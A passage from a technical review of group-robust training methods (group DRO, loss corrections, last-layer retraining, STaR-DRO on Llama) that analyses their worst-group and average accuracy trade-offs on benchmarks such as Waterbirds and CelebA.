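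Menon and colleagues limit their claim to "certain settings", and both corrections assume that the network has already learned features that can distinguish the rare group. They argue that overparameterization itself need not cause poor worst-group error, because the model may already contain the information it needs. Choosing the threshold by worst-group accuracy would still require held-out data with group labels.

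### No training errors, but some remaining loss

Some of these methods avoid the need for regularization, while others replace it with something that has a similar effect. A loss with a polynomial tail, for example, leaves some training loss that group DRO can use, as a strong penalty does, but still lets the model classify every training example correctly.

When a model trains on a single example with an input of length 1 and a starting margin m of about zero, an exponential loss falls to about 0.000001 by the time the learning rate times the number of steps reaches 1,000,000. A loss of 1/m falls only to about 0.007, some 7,000 times higher. The model has fitted the label in both cases, but with the second loss, example weights can still affect training. Like flooding, the polynomial tail lets a model reach zero training error without its training loss vanishing, though the loss keeps falling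 slowly.

Multiplicative corrections let the training loss vanish but change which of the many perfect fits the model approaches. They are therefore the clearest exception to the claim that a robust method needs strong regularization. The exception comes from the corrected margins, because the group weights still have no effect in the limit.

Kini and colleagues also studied how the corrections interact with weight decay, using a small linear model. They chose weight decay weak enough that the model still fitted every label. The parameter vector eventually stopped growing, and the final accuracy closely matched that of an unpenalized model stopped when its parameter vector reached the same length. With multiplicative corrections and a decay factor of 0.001, accuracy after a million steps was about the same as after 300 steps without decay. When training stopped before the model fitted every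 label, additive corrections could beat multiplicative ones. The best correction therefore depends on the regularization, and a loss designed for endless training may need retuning if early stopping is added.

Neither kind of loss has closed the generalization gap for the worst group. Wang and colleagues' fully fitted model, trained with the polynomial-tailed loss, correctly classified all 33 blond men in the training set but had a worst-group test accuracy of 53.3%. Group DRO with the same loss reached 66.5%. For the best Waterbirds model with corrected margins, the gap was about 20 points, compared with 13 for group DRO with a strong penalty in 2019. The new losses keep the weights or corrections effective, as regularization does for group DRO, but they appear to do less to limit memorization of the rare group.

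The theory doesn't yet show whether these losses could do more in a deep network. Kini and colleagues' analysis and the proofs for the polynomial tail both treat the features as fixed. Kini and colleagues describe this as far from practice, where a network learns its features together with its classifier. Changing the loss could also change those features, which neither analysis covers.

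## Does the condition hold for fine-tuned language models and retrained last layers?

Most of the experiments so far trained every parameter of a ResNet50 or a BERT model. Practitioners now often start from a much larger pretrained network and train only a small part of it, such as added parameters or the final layer. A mostly frozen model has fewer ways to memorize a rare group, so it may need less regularization, or a different kind.

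### Group-robust fine-tuning on Llama

*STaR-DRO* applies a variant of group DRO to Llama language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models annotate messages between patients and medical staff. For each sentence, they list the kinds of communication it contains, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and quote the words that support each label. The nine main categories serve as the groups, so the difficulty comes from hard labels rather than a spurious attribute. The training set has only 1,268 sentences.

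Training adjusts only adapters, which are pairs of small matrices whose product is added to the frozen pretrained parameters. Training lasts three epochs, and the group weights take effect from the second.

The method changes group DRO's update to use a running average of each group's loss, because a batch of three sentences gives a very noisy estimate. It then divides each running average by the mean over the groups in the current batch. Ordinary group DRO barely moves its weights when two groups have losses of 0.0001 and 0.0004. With this method, if the groups are equally common, those losses give signals of 0.4 and 1.6, the same as losses of 0.1 and 0.4 would. The new update also lets an easy group's weight fall to exactly zero, which group DRO's exponential update never does.

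The training loss does not use these weights directly. With G groups, a group of weight q gets the multiplier

m = 1 + (U − 1) e^γ, where e = (Gq − 1)/(G − 1), or zero if that is negative

U is the upper limit on the multiplier, and γ controls how quickly the multiplier rises. A group at or below the uniform weight of 1/G keeps a multiplier of 1. With the paper's default settings of U = 15 and γ = 0.75, the two heaviest of the nine groups each end up with a weight of about 0.25, which gives a multiplier of about 4.4.

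This weighting reduces the influence of easy groups, although the paper presents it as a way to emphasize hard groups without reducing the weight of easy ones. The loss is divided by the sum of the multipliers, so in a batch with one example whose multiplier is 4.4 and two whose multiplier is 1, each easy example's share of the weight falls from 33% to 16%.

Rescaling the losses keeps the group weights changing, but the multipliers remain positive and bounded, and Zhai and colleagues' theorems cover such weights. A linear model trained this way until it fitted every example would therefore reach the same solution as ordinary training.

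### Which groups the rule favours

The two groups with the largest weights, giving information and patients' partnership behaviour, are also the two most common, with more than 65% of the labels between them. The update rule may partly explain this. A group missing from a batch gets a signal of zero, so its weight shrinks relative to those of the groups that are present. If two groups are equally hard but one appears in every batch and the other in every tenth, the first gains weight ten times as fast. The balanced sampling that Sagawa and colleagues used with group DRO avoids this problem.

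The common groups were also harder in this task. On the 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average validation loss of 0.358 on the common groups and 0.313 on the rare ones. Standard group DRO reduced the loss on the rare groups to 0.286, and the new method reduced it to 0.285, practically the same. The new method's advantage came from the common groups, where its loss was 0.309 and group DRO's was 0.332. These results therefore provide little evidence about groups like the 56 waterbirds on land, which are both rare and hard.

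The next table gives the F1 score (0 to 100) for the main categories. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted labels that are correct, with recall, the share of correct labels that the model predicts.

| Llama model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| 3 billion | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| 8 billion | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
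| 70 billion | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

The new method raised F1 by one to two points on the three larger models but not on the smallest, although the paper claims an improvement at all four sizes. Standard group DRO lowered F1 on the three smaller models. This F1 score pools all labels, so common categories dominate it and it doesn't measure worst-group accuracy.

On the 3-billion-parameter model, standard group DRO reduced the average group loss from 0.328 to 0.301, but F1 fell by two points. According to the paper, the loss covers every token the model writes, including formatting, while F1 changes only when a label changes. A lower validation loss is therefore weak evidence of better labels.

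### What the weight decay study can show

*STaR-DRO* reports that a tenfold increase in weight decay lowered every group's validation loss, by amounts ranging from 0.016 for the group with the lowest loss to 0.068 for patients' partnership behaviour. It gives the same explanation as Sagawa and colleagues, that extra weight on a hard group can lead a model either to learn something that carries over to new data or to memorize that group's training examples, depending on the regularization. The paper recommends weight decay coefficients of roughly 0.05 to 0.15 and advises treating weight decay as part of the robust method.

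The pattern is consistent with memorization, but the experiment does not establish memorization as the cause. Testing for it would require comparing each group's training loss with its validation loss, and the study reports only validation loss. The study also varied weight decay only under the new method. Ordinary fine-tuning might have improved by the same amount, in which case the benefit would have nothing to do with reweighting.

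The size of the effect, a reduction of about a fifth in a group's loss, is also hard to explain. By the same arithmetic as for BERT's weight decay, with 1,268 sentences, batches of three and a learning rate falling from 0.0002 to zero, three epochs would shrink an adapter's parameters by only about 1.3% in total at a coefficient of 0.1 and 0.13% at 0.01. The comparison gives one loss per group at each coefficient, with no spread over repeated runs, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the effect.

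Weight decay acts differently on adapters than on BERT, which gained nothing from an ℓ2 penalty in the 2019 experiments. Shrinking an adapter reduces how much it changes the pretrained model, so the penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, much like the penalty in Zhai and colleagues' theorems. A strong penalty on adapters therefore can't erase what the model learned in pretraining.

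All of these runs also stopped after three epochs, the same length as the early-stopped BERT runs in 2019. They therefore don't test what happens to the group weights if fine-tuning continues until the model has memorized its training sentences. On the three smaller models, tuned weight decay and a short run were not enough to make standard group DRO beat ordinary fine-tuning.

### How large should the weights be for a retrained last layer?

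Last-layer retraining fits a single linear layer on fixed features, usually with limited held-out data, so it can have about as many parameters as examples, or fewer. *Thumb on the Scale* studies this range using the ratio δ = d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of retraining examples. When δ is below 1, the classifier often cannot fit every example, so the loss weights affect the solution training reaches, which raises the question of how large they should be.

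The analysis assumes two classes with Gaussian features that have the same spread in every direction, and it uses the squared loss. It lets d and n grow together at a fixed ratio. If the minority class has a share π₊ of the examples and the majority a share π₋, the weight on minority examples that makes the two classes' error rates equal is

ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ/(2π₊ − δ)

The first term is the usual weight, which makes the two classes count equally. The second is a correction that grows with δ. For a minority share of 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4, the correction is 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 3, and the total is 7.

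The formula simplifies to (n₋ − d/2)/(n₊ − d/2), where n₋ and n₊ are the numbers of majority and minority examples. With 800 majority examples, 200 minority examples and 200 features, this is 700/100, or 7 again. Fitting the features in effect uses up 100 examples from each class, an eighth of the majority but half of the minority.

| δ | Best weight for a minority share of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
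| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 13 |
| 0.39 | 121 |
| 0.4 or more | none equalizes the errors |

The formula works only when δ is less than twice the minority share, so the minority class must have more than half as many examples as there are features. Above that threshold, the minority's error stays higher than the majority's at any weight, and the best option is to raise the weight indefinitely. Weighting therefore partly fails well before the model can fit all its data. At a minority share of 0.05, this failure begins at δ = 0.1.

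The error rates below, in percent, come from solving the paper's equations for its main example, in which each class mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint.

| Correction | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 1.7 |
| Weight of 4 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Weight of 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Discarding majority examples | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The paper describes the weight of 7 as strongly outperforming the usual one, but by these equations it lowers the higher of the two error rates only from 5.7% to 5.5%, and using the best weight matters far less than using any sensible one.

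Discarding majority examples does much worse than reweighting, because it leaves 400 examples for 200 features and so raises δ from 0.2 to 0.5. Idrissi and colleagues found the opposite ranking for large networks with weak regularization, where subsampling lost far less accuracy than reweighting. The two results are compatible because reweighting eventually stops affecting a network that can fit every training example, which makes subsampling worth the lost data. Reweighting still affects a small classifier, and discarding examples leaves it with too little data.

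### Counting the features that matter

The theory depends on d, which is hard to determine. ResNet50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer. With d = 2,048, retraining that layer on 20% of the Waterbirds training images (959 images) gives δ ≈ 2.1, so the layer could fit every example. But the four principal components that Chaudhuri and colleagues kept account for about 99% of the variance. With d = 4, δ is only 0.004, and the correction to the usual weight is negligible.

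*Thumb on the Scale* counts features in the second way. It fine-tuned a ResNet34 and retrained the last layer with the squared loss on small random subsets of the validation data, ten for each size. One task was recognizing straight hair in CelebA, which 21% of the images have, and the other was telling airplanes from trucks in CIFAR-10, with 9% airplanes. By the 99% criterion, the first task has three effective dimensions and the second has two.

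With 20 retraining images, the formula raises the weight from the usual 3.8 to about 5.3 for CelebA and from 10 to about 21 for CIFAR-10. In both cases, the paper found the larger weight gave more balanced accuracy, though 20 CIFAR-10 images include only one or two airplanes and the results were very noisy. With 1,000 CelebA images, the formula gives nearly the same weight as the usual ratio, but neither weight was the best in practice. The paper suggests a small shift between validation and test data may be the cause.

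The evidence covers only rare classes, and the paper leaves groups defined by a spurious attribute for future work. The 99% threshold is a rule of thumb. The components it drops hold little variance, but a classifier trained for long enough can still use them to fit individual examples.

### Why retraining helps even on imbalanced data

In 2023, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reported that retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. Such data do not favour the rare groups, so the gain needed an explanation. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested two possible explanations in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, using the usual ResNet50 and BERT models and retraining the last layer without explicit regularization.

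Their initial hypothesis combined two effects of long training. In neural collapse, the features of all training examples in a class converge towards the class mean, which the largest group dominates. Held-out examples do not collapse, because the network never trained on them. Retraining the last layer on them would then lead gradient descent to a max-margin classifier, which can have good worst-group accuracy under some conditions.

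The experiments did not support either part. Hill and colleagues measured collapse by the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between class means. This ratio should fall towards zero, but it did not on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. However, they seem to have measured ResNet50's features before the network averages them over positions in the image, because their feature vectors have 100,352 entries, exactly 49 times the 2,048 that the last layer receives. The averaged features might collapse sooner.

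The retrained layer also had not reached the max-margin direction after ten times the usual number of steps, as Soudry and colleagues' slow 1/log t rate predicts. The smallest margin in a group did not predict that group's test accuracy well. The correlations, from only three random seeds, were about 0.3 on Waterbirds, about 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments.

Ordinary training stops well before a retrained last layer reaches the limit at which example weights lose their effect. It therefore acts as mild early stopping, even when nobody intends it as regularization.

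Hill and colleagues support a simpler explanation, that retraining helps when the held-out data have a better balance of groups than the original training data. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the first training stage and the held-out set, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, the models without retraining were also trained on the held-out examples. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the first-stage data, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced.

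The two methods had similar worst-group accuracies when they used data with the same balance. The correlation between these accuracies averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments but only about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.8 on MultiNLI, so the explanation is less complete for the last two datasets.

The result also held without class balancing. On all four datasets, retraining on an equally imbalanced set either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ordinary training. On MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced, ordinary training beat every version of retraining.

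Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to details of the procedure. On Waterbirds, the 2023 experiments used half of the validation set for retraining, and its groups are more balanced than those in the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the experiments used repeated sampling to balance the classes in the first stage. This harms the full network on those datasets, which left more room for retraining to improve on it.

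Automatic feature reweighting, a method that needs no group labels for retraining, improves the balance indirectly. It weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original model gives to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one at p = 0.9. Ordinary models do worst on rare groups, so those groups get more weight. Like *Just Train Twice*, the method uses the first model's mistakes in place of group labels.

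### Balancing the whole network or only the last layer

*The Group Robustness is in the Details*, by LaBonte and colleagues, showed that balancing classes through weights or repeated sampling gradually stops helping and then does harm if a whole network trains for long enough. Hill and colleagues repeated the test with groups instead of classes. On CelebA and CivilComments, both forms of group balancing made worst-group accuracy fall sharply during training. Weighting the loss also caused a collapse on MultiNLI and a mild decline on Waterbirds. Discarding examples to balance the groups caused no such collapse.

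The collapse on MultiNLI adds to the 2019 result on that dataset because it occurred under a fixed weighting that gave the rare groups their full share from the start. Hill and colleagues attribute the collapse to too much weight on noisy minority examples, a form of memorization.

Retraining only the last layer avoids much of this instability because the features are fixed and cannot change to memorize the rare groups. On CelebA, weighting the classes during full training gave very poor worst-group accuracy. Retraining that network's last layer with balanced classes brought its worst-group accuracy to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network's. The features were evidently good enough to distinguish the rare group, and most of the problem was in the last layer.

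When the last layer was retrained on held-out data with group labels, discarding examples consistently beat repeated sampling and loss weighting on CelebA, whichever method had trained the features. *Thumb on the Scale* predicts that discarding should do worse, or at best tie when δ is close to zero. The theory's assumptions may not hold here, because the groups in CelebA differ in more than their means and Hill and colleagues did not correct their weights for δ. But a correction is unlikely to explain the gap if only a few features matter, since the corrected and uncorrected weights are then almost equal. For last layers, the theory is a good reason to prefer weighting, but the CelebA result is a reason to try discarding as well.

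### Repairing a model that has already finished training

Practitioners often receive a trained model and later discover that it relies on a spurious attribute. Delzer and Bender compared group DRO with last-layer retraining in this situation, on synthetic and real images. To make the test hard, they used little data and a very strong spurious correlation that was also present in the validation set. Each dataset had two versions, one with the spurious attribute spread symmetrically across the classes and one with it spread asymmetrically.

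Last-layer retraining, as Hill and colleagues define it, largely avoids the vanishing loss that often left group DRO with negligible updates on these models. The new layer starts untrained, so its loss is high, and it learns from examples that the network has not fitted, so it has a training signal without a penalty. The method does need enough examples from the rare groups, which Delzer and Bender's datasets lacked.

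The comparison included last-layer retraining partly because it is fast and easy to implement. It fits a single linear layer, whereas group DRO normally updates the entire network. Methods based on explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than both last-layer retraining and group DRO. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds copies of training images, each altered just enough to flip the model's decision. Like discarding examples, this changes the training data instead of the weights, but it adds examples that break the spurious correlation instead of removing those that support it.

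## What does it cost in average accuracy?

Models that do better on a rare group usually do a little worse on average. This may be because strong regularization or early stopping keeps the network from learning things that help every group, or because the robust objective trades accuracy on common groups for accuracy on rare ones. The 2019 group DRO experiments help separate these causes because they include both the robust and standard objectives, with and without strong regularization.

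### Regularization or the robust objective

The table gives average test accuracy, in percent, for the runs whose worst-group results appeared earlier. The last column compares group DRO with ERM under standard settings.

| Dataset | Setting | ERM | Group DRO | Group DRO minus standard ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | +0.1 |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | −0.7 |
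| Waterbirds | early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | −4.1 |
| CelebA | standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | −0.1 |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | −1.3 |
| CelebA | early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | −3.0 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | −0.5 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | −1.1 |

On Waterbirds, the regularization penalty alone lowered ERM's average accuracy by 1.6 points, and switching to group DRO recovered 0.9 of them. About 0.7 points of that recovery came from the smallest group, waterbirds on land. This group makes up 1.2% of the weighted average, and its accuracy rose from 21.3% to 84.6%.

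Early stopping lowered ERM's average accuracy on Waterbirds by 3.5 points, and replacing ERM with group DRO lowered it by only 0.6 more. After a single epoch of about 38 steps, ERM averaged 93.8%, below the 95% that a model could reach from the background alone, so the network had not finished learning even the easy groups.

On CelebA, by contrast, the drop in average accuracy came almost entirely from group DRO. Compared with ERM under the same regularization, it lowered the average by 2.3 points with the strong penalty and by 2.8 points with early stopping. Stopping ERM after one epoch, about 1,270 steps, lowered its average by only 0.2 points. The strong penalty raised ERM's average by a full point, probably because it reduced overfitting across the whole dataset, although that run also used a lower learning rate. On MultiNLI, early stopping did not lower ERM's average, and group DRO then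 lowered it by 1.4 points.

Without strong regularization, group DRO barely lowered average accuracy on CelebA, but it didn't improve worst-group accuracy either. With strong regularization, it improved worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy.

The loss in average accuracy also depends on the baseline. On CelebA, the penalized model has the highest ERM average, 95.8%, compared with 94.8% for the standard model. Relative to the penalized ERM model, group DRO loses 2.3 points with the penalty and 4.0 with early stopping. Each result also comes from a single run. Sagawa and colleagues report standard errors of 0.1 to 0.3 points for similar averages, and these don't include variation between training runs, so the smallest differences in the table mean little.

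Sagawa and colleagues call the drop in average accuracy small, which is fair in percentage points but less so when counted in errors. Among 1,000 new photographs with the same mixture of groups as the Waterbirds training set, about 12 would show waterbirds on land. The early-stopped group DRO model would get at least three more of these right than standard ERM, but it would make 41 more mistakes across all 1,000.

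### The price after a wider search

Sagawa and colleagues also compared ERM, reweighting and group DRO after tuning each. For the image datasets, they tried three penalty strengths per method and stopped each run at its best epoch. For group DRO, they also tuned the group adjustment, a parameter described below, at the strongest penalty. In every case they kept the model with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. Each cell gives worst-group test accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent.

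| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 / 97.0 | 88.0 / 95.1 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 / 94.9 | 83.3 / 92.9 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 / 82.8 | 64.8 / 81.2 | 77.7 / 81.4 |

Compared with ERM, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 27.7 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 41.1 points and average accuracy fell by 2.0, and on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose by 11.3 points and average accuracy fell by 1.4.

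On Waterbirds, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy by 24.3 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.9. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by only 3.4 points more and lowered average accuracy by another 1.6. On CelebA, the two methods had the same average accuracy, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 5.6 points higher, a difference of about one and a half standard errors.

On MultiNLI, reweighting did worse than ERM on both measures. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that it overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Tuning may partly explain the result, since Idrissi and colleagues later found reweighting two points ahead of ERM on the same dataset with a much larger hyperparameter search.

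The search made group DRO's loss in average accuracy look larger because it ranked models by worst-group accuracy alone. Under that criterion, a small gain in worst-group accuracy outweighs any drop in average accuracy. On Waterbirds, the earlier run with a strong penalty had a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% and an average accuracy of 96.6%, but the search selected a model with 91.4% and 93.5%. Someone who cared about both numbers might well have kept the first model.

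### Why a robust model should lose something

Average accuracy is a weighted sum, so if p_g is group g's share of the data and a_g is the accuracy on it, then

change in average accuracy = Σ_g p_g × (change in a_g)

A large gain for a very small group adds little to this sum, but that alone doesn't lower average accuracy, because a better model could improve every group. Average accuracy falls because a spurious attribute does predict the label in the training distribution, so a model that ignores it loses useful evidence.

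Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and 95% of each appear on their usual background. The bird's features are summarized by one number, x, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +2 for waterbirds and −2 for landbirds. A model that uses only x predicts "waterbird" when x is above zero, and is right 97.7% of the time in every group.

If the classifier can also use the background, x contributes log-odds of 4x and the background adds or subtracts log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. The threshold with the best average accuracy therefore shifts to −0.74 on water and +0.74 on land. The minority here is the birds on the unusual background.

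| Threshold shift | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (best average) | 99.7 | 89.7 | 99.2 |
| 0.37 | 99.1 | 94.9 | 98.9 |
| 0 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 |

Ignoring the background lowers average accuracy by 1.5 points and raises minority-group accuracy by 8. More training data would not recover the 1.5 points, because the figures in the table are already calculated for a model that uses the exact distributions.

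Average accuracy is flat near its maximum, so it falls slowly at first as the model moves away from the best-average one, then faster. Halving the shift raises minority accuracy by 5.2 points and lowers average accuracy by 0.3, while removing the other half adds 2.9 points and lowers the average by 1.2. The Waterbirds results show the same pattern. Moving from standard ERM to group DRO with a strong penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 24.6 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.7. The model selected by the wider search gained another 6.8 points but lost another 3.1 points of average accuracy.

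Ignoring the background lowers average accuracy less when the bird is easier to see. If the means of x were +3 and −3, the drop would be less than 0.1 points. The drop also depends on the spurious attribute keeping its usual frequency, so it shrinks as more birds appear on the unusual background. In the example, once about a fifth of the new photographs show birds on the unusual background, the model that ignores the background also has the higher average accuracy.

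### Group adjustments

The last few points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds came from a modification of group DRO. Even with a strong penalty, the smallest group there kept a far larger generalization gap than the largest, so equal training losses lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues responded by adding an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss:

minimize over θ: max_g { L_g(θ) + C/√n_g }

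Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a constant tuned between 0 and 5. The term's form comes from theoretical bounds in which the generalization gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The term changes which group counts as the worst under group DRO, but it has no effect on training under ERM because it only adds a constant to the average loss.

With C = 2, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. To balance the two groups, training has to bring the loss on waterbirds on land about 0.23 below the loss on landbirds on land. The same C has much less effect on CelebA, where even the smallest group has 1,387 examples and the term differs by about 0.05 between the smallest and largest groups.

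| Dataset | Adjustment | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | none | 84.6 | 96.6 |
| Waterbirds | C/√n | 90.5 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | none | 86.7 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | C/√n | 87.8 | 93.4 |

On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points, removing more than a third of that group's errors, but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. The gain for waterbirds on land adds only about 0.1 points to the weighted average, so losses in the other groups must have lowered it by about 3 points. If all of that loss came from landbirds on land, their accuracy fell by about 4 points.

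On CelebA, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points, which is well within the standard error, and lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points. Sagawa and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the penalty, which had already made the groups' generalization gaps more similar.

A larger constant C can lower worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, C = 2 gave the best worst-group validation accuracy and roughly equal accuracies across groups. At C = 4, accuracy rose further on the small groups but fell on landbirds on land, and worst-group accuracy dropped.

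The adjustment doesn't remove the need for regularization. If every group's training loss is zero, the objective equals C divided by the square root of the smallest group's size. No model can go lower, because that group's loss cannot be negative, so a fully fitted ERM model is still optimal. Sagawa and colleagues tested the adjustment together with a strong penalty, and report that it also helped when used with early stopping.

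### How much of the loss is avoidable

A method can also lose average accuracy because it trains the network badly. Phan and colleagues followed a ResNet50 through group DRO training on Waterbirds and found that accuracy peaked at different times for different groups. When the minority reached about 91%, the majority was still at about 90.5%. By the time the majority had converged, the minority had fallen to 88%. Any stopping epoch therefore loses some accuracy on one of them, because of the course of training and not because of the background's value as evidence.

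Their own method, controllable prompt tuning, is designed to improve all groups at once. Each training step uses an update chosen to lower the highest group loss while limiting the harm to the other groups. The method can also be used with a large pretrained image model that is kept frozen, so that training changes only a few vectors added to the model's input. These have about 0.4% as many parameters as a ResNet50. With this setup, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 64.4% and an average accuracy of 97.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 93.5% and 96.3% for their method. On CelebA, ordinary training had 58.3% and 95.6%, and their method had 92.0% and 93.2%. Average accuracy was therefore 1.2 points lower on Waterbirds and 2.4 points lower on CelebA, while worst-group accuracy was 29 and 34 points higher.

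With a fully trained ResNet50 on CelebA, the method had almost the same average accuracy as group DRO (92.7% against 92.9%) and a worst-group accuracy 5 points higher. Some of the accuracy loss under group DRO is therefore avoidable. The method's ResNet50 result on Waterbirds cannot be right as printed, because its average of 90.9% is below its worst-group accuracy of 91.9%.

The quality of the pretrained features also affects how much average accuracy is lost, as the example with the clearer bird would suggest. Phan and colleagues applied group DRO to two versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, again training only a few added vectors. With a ResNet50 image encoder, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 12.1 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.7. With a much larger vision transformer, it raised worst-group accuracy by 6.2 points and lowered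 average accuracy by 1.6.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are harder to interpret. *Elastic Representation* includes a theoretical argument that its feature penalties do little harm on data like the training data. Its average accuracies on Waterbirds can't be used to test this, because they probably weight the groups differently from the ERM baseline. *Elastic Representation* and Phan and colleagues also both list group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 86.3%, apparently copied from the same earlier experiments, but one gives an average accuracy of 90.5% and the other 92.9%. Depending on which is right, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 4.3 or 1.9 points.

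*STaR-DRO* gives a cleaner comparison because all the methods were trained in the same study. Its pooled F1 score behaves like an average, and standard group DRO lowered it on all but the largest Llama model. Delzer and Bender's 2026 reproducibility study also found lower accuracy and confidence on majority groups.

### Choosing a point between the two goals

Since the first gains are cheap and the last ones expensive, many users will want a model somewhere between ERM and group DRO. One way to get it is to mix the two objectives. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, propose this for language models that learn from people's preferences between pairs of answers, where the groups can be countries or other populations with different preferences. Their mixed objective is

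minimize over θ: (1 − χ) Σ_g μ_g L_g(θ) + χ max_g L_g(θ)

The weights μ_g are fixed in advance and add up to 1, and χ lies between 0 and 1. At χ = 1, this is group DRO. At χ = 0, it is ERM if each μ_g is that group's share of the training data, and reweighting if the μ_g are all equal.

The mixture limits how far the opponent in group DRO can move the weights. Each group's effective weight is (1 − χ)μ_g plus χ times the weight the opponent chooses. On Waterbirds, with μ_g set to the training shares and χ = 0.5, the weight on landbirds on land is always at least 36%, and the weight on waterbirds on land can range from 0.6% to 51%.

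Like the group adjustment, the mixture does not replace regularization, because a model with zero loss on every example minimizes both terms. The mixture also keeps every group's weight above zero, which is one of the conditions under which Zhai and colleagues proved that weights lose their effect. Ramesh and colleagues used the plain worst-group objective in their experiments and left tuning χ to future work, so it is an open question how smoothly χ moves a real model between the two goals.

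Phan and colleagues tested a control of this kind. They multiplied each group's loss by a chosen number and trained until the products were about equal, so a group with a multiplier of 2 should end with half the loss of a group with a multiplier of 1. The table shows their results on CelebA after one epoch, in percent. The first two columns are the two dark-haired groups.

| Training | 44% of data | 41% of data | Blond women (14%) | Blond men (1%) | Average |
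|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 92.0 | 92.5 | 91.5 | 86.1 | 92.1 |
| All numbers equal | 92.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 91.7 | 93.1 |
| Blond men doubled | 92.0 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
| Blond women doubled | 91.2 | 91.8 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 92.0 |

When every group has the same number, the model beats group DRO in every group. Doubling the number assigned to blond men raised their accuracy by 3.9 points, which added 0.04 points to the average. But one of the dark-haired groups lost 2.3 points, which subtracted 0.94. That group became the worst, at 91.1%, so both average and worst-group accuracy fell. The only overall measure that improved was the unweighted mean of the four groups, which rose from 92.7% to 93.0%, although Phan and colleagues describe these settings as improving overall performance.

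On Waterbirds, they also used the control in the other direction, to favour the majority groups in the two CLIP models. This raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points and lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.4 to 1.7 points. Near the balanced end, one point of average accuracy therefore trades for about one point of worst-group accuracy, far from the 35-to-1 rate at which group DRO with a strong penalty first improved on ERM.

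Economists and statisticians describe such choices with a frontier, the set of models that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on the other. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies this frontier for two groups that have to share one linear model. Its motivating example is lending, where people commonly read US law as forbidding separate models for different groups. The paper compares models on each group's error and on the gap between the two errors. A model is on the frontier if any other model that does better on one of these three measures does worse on another.

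In the usual case, where each group has lower error than the other under the model that is best for it, varying a weight λ from 0 to 1 traces the whole frontier. Each λ gives the model that minimizes λ times the first group's error plus (1 − λ) times the second's. Setting λ to the first group's population share gives ERM, and λ = 0.5 gives reweighting. Group DRO finds the λ at which the two errors are equal.

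In the other case, one group has a higher error than the other even under the model that suits it best. Equalizing the errors would then mean making the easier group worse without helping the harder one. Group DRO minimizes only the higher error, so it picks the harder group's best model and does not raise the easier group's error further to match.

All of this assumes that the planner knows the true distributions. Fallah and colleagues show that with limited data, the fitted model deviates from the intended point on the frontier. This can raise one group's error and lower the other's while barely changing the weighted error, so the planner gets a different trade-off from the one set by λ. Their bound on this deviation holds for all λ at once and shrinks with the inverse square root of each group's sample size, the same scale as the C/√n adjustment. By that measure, the uncertainty for the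 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for the landbirds on land.

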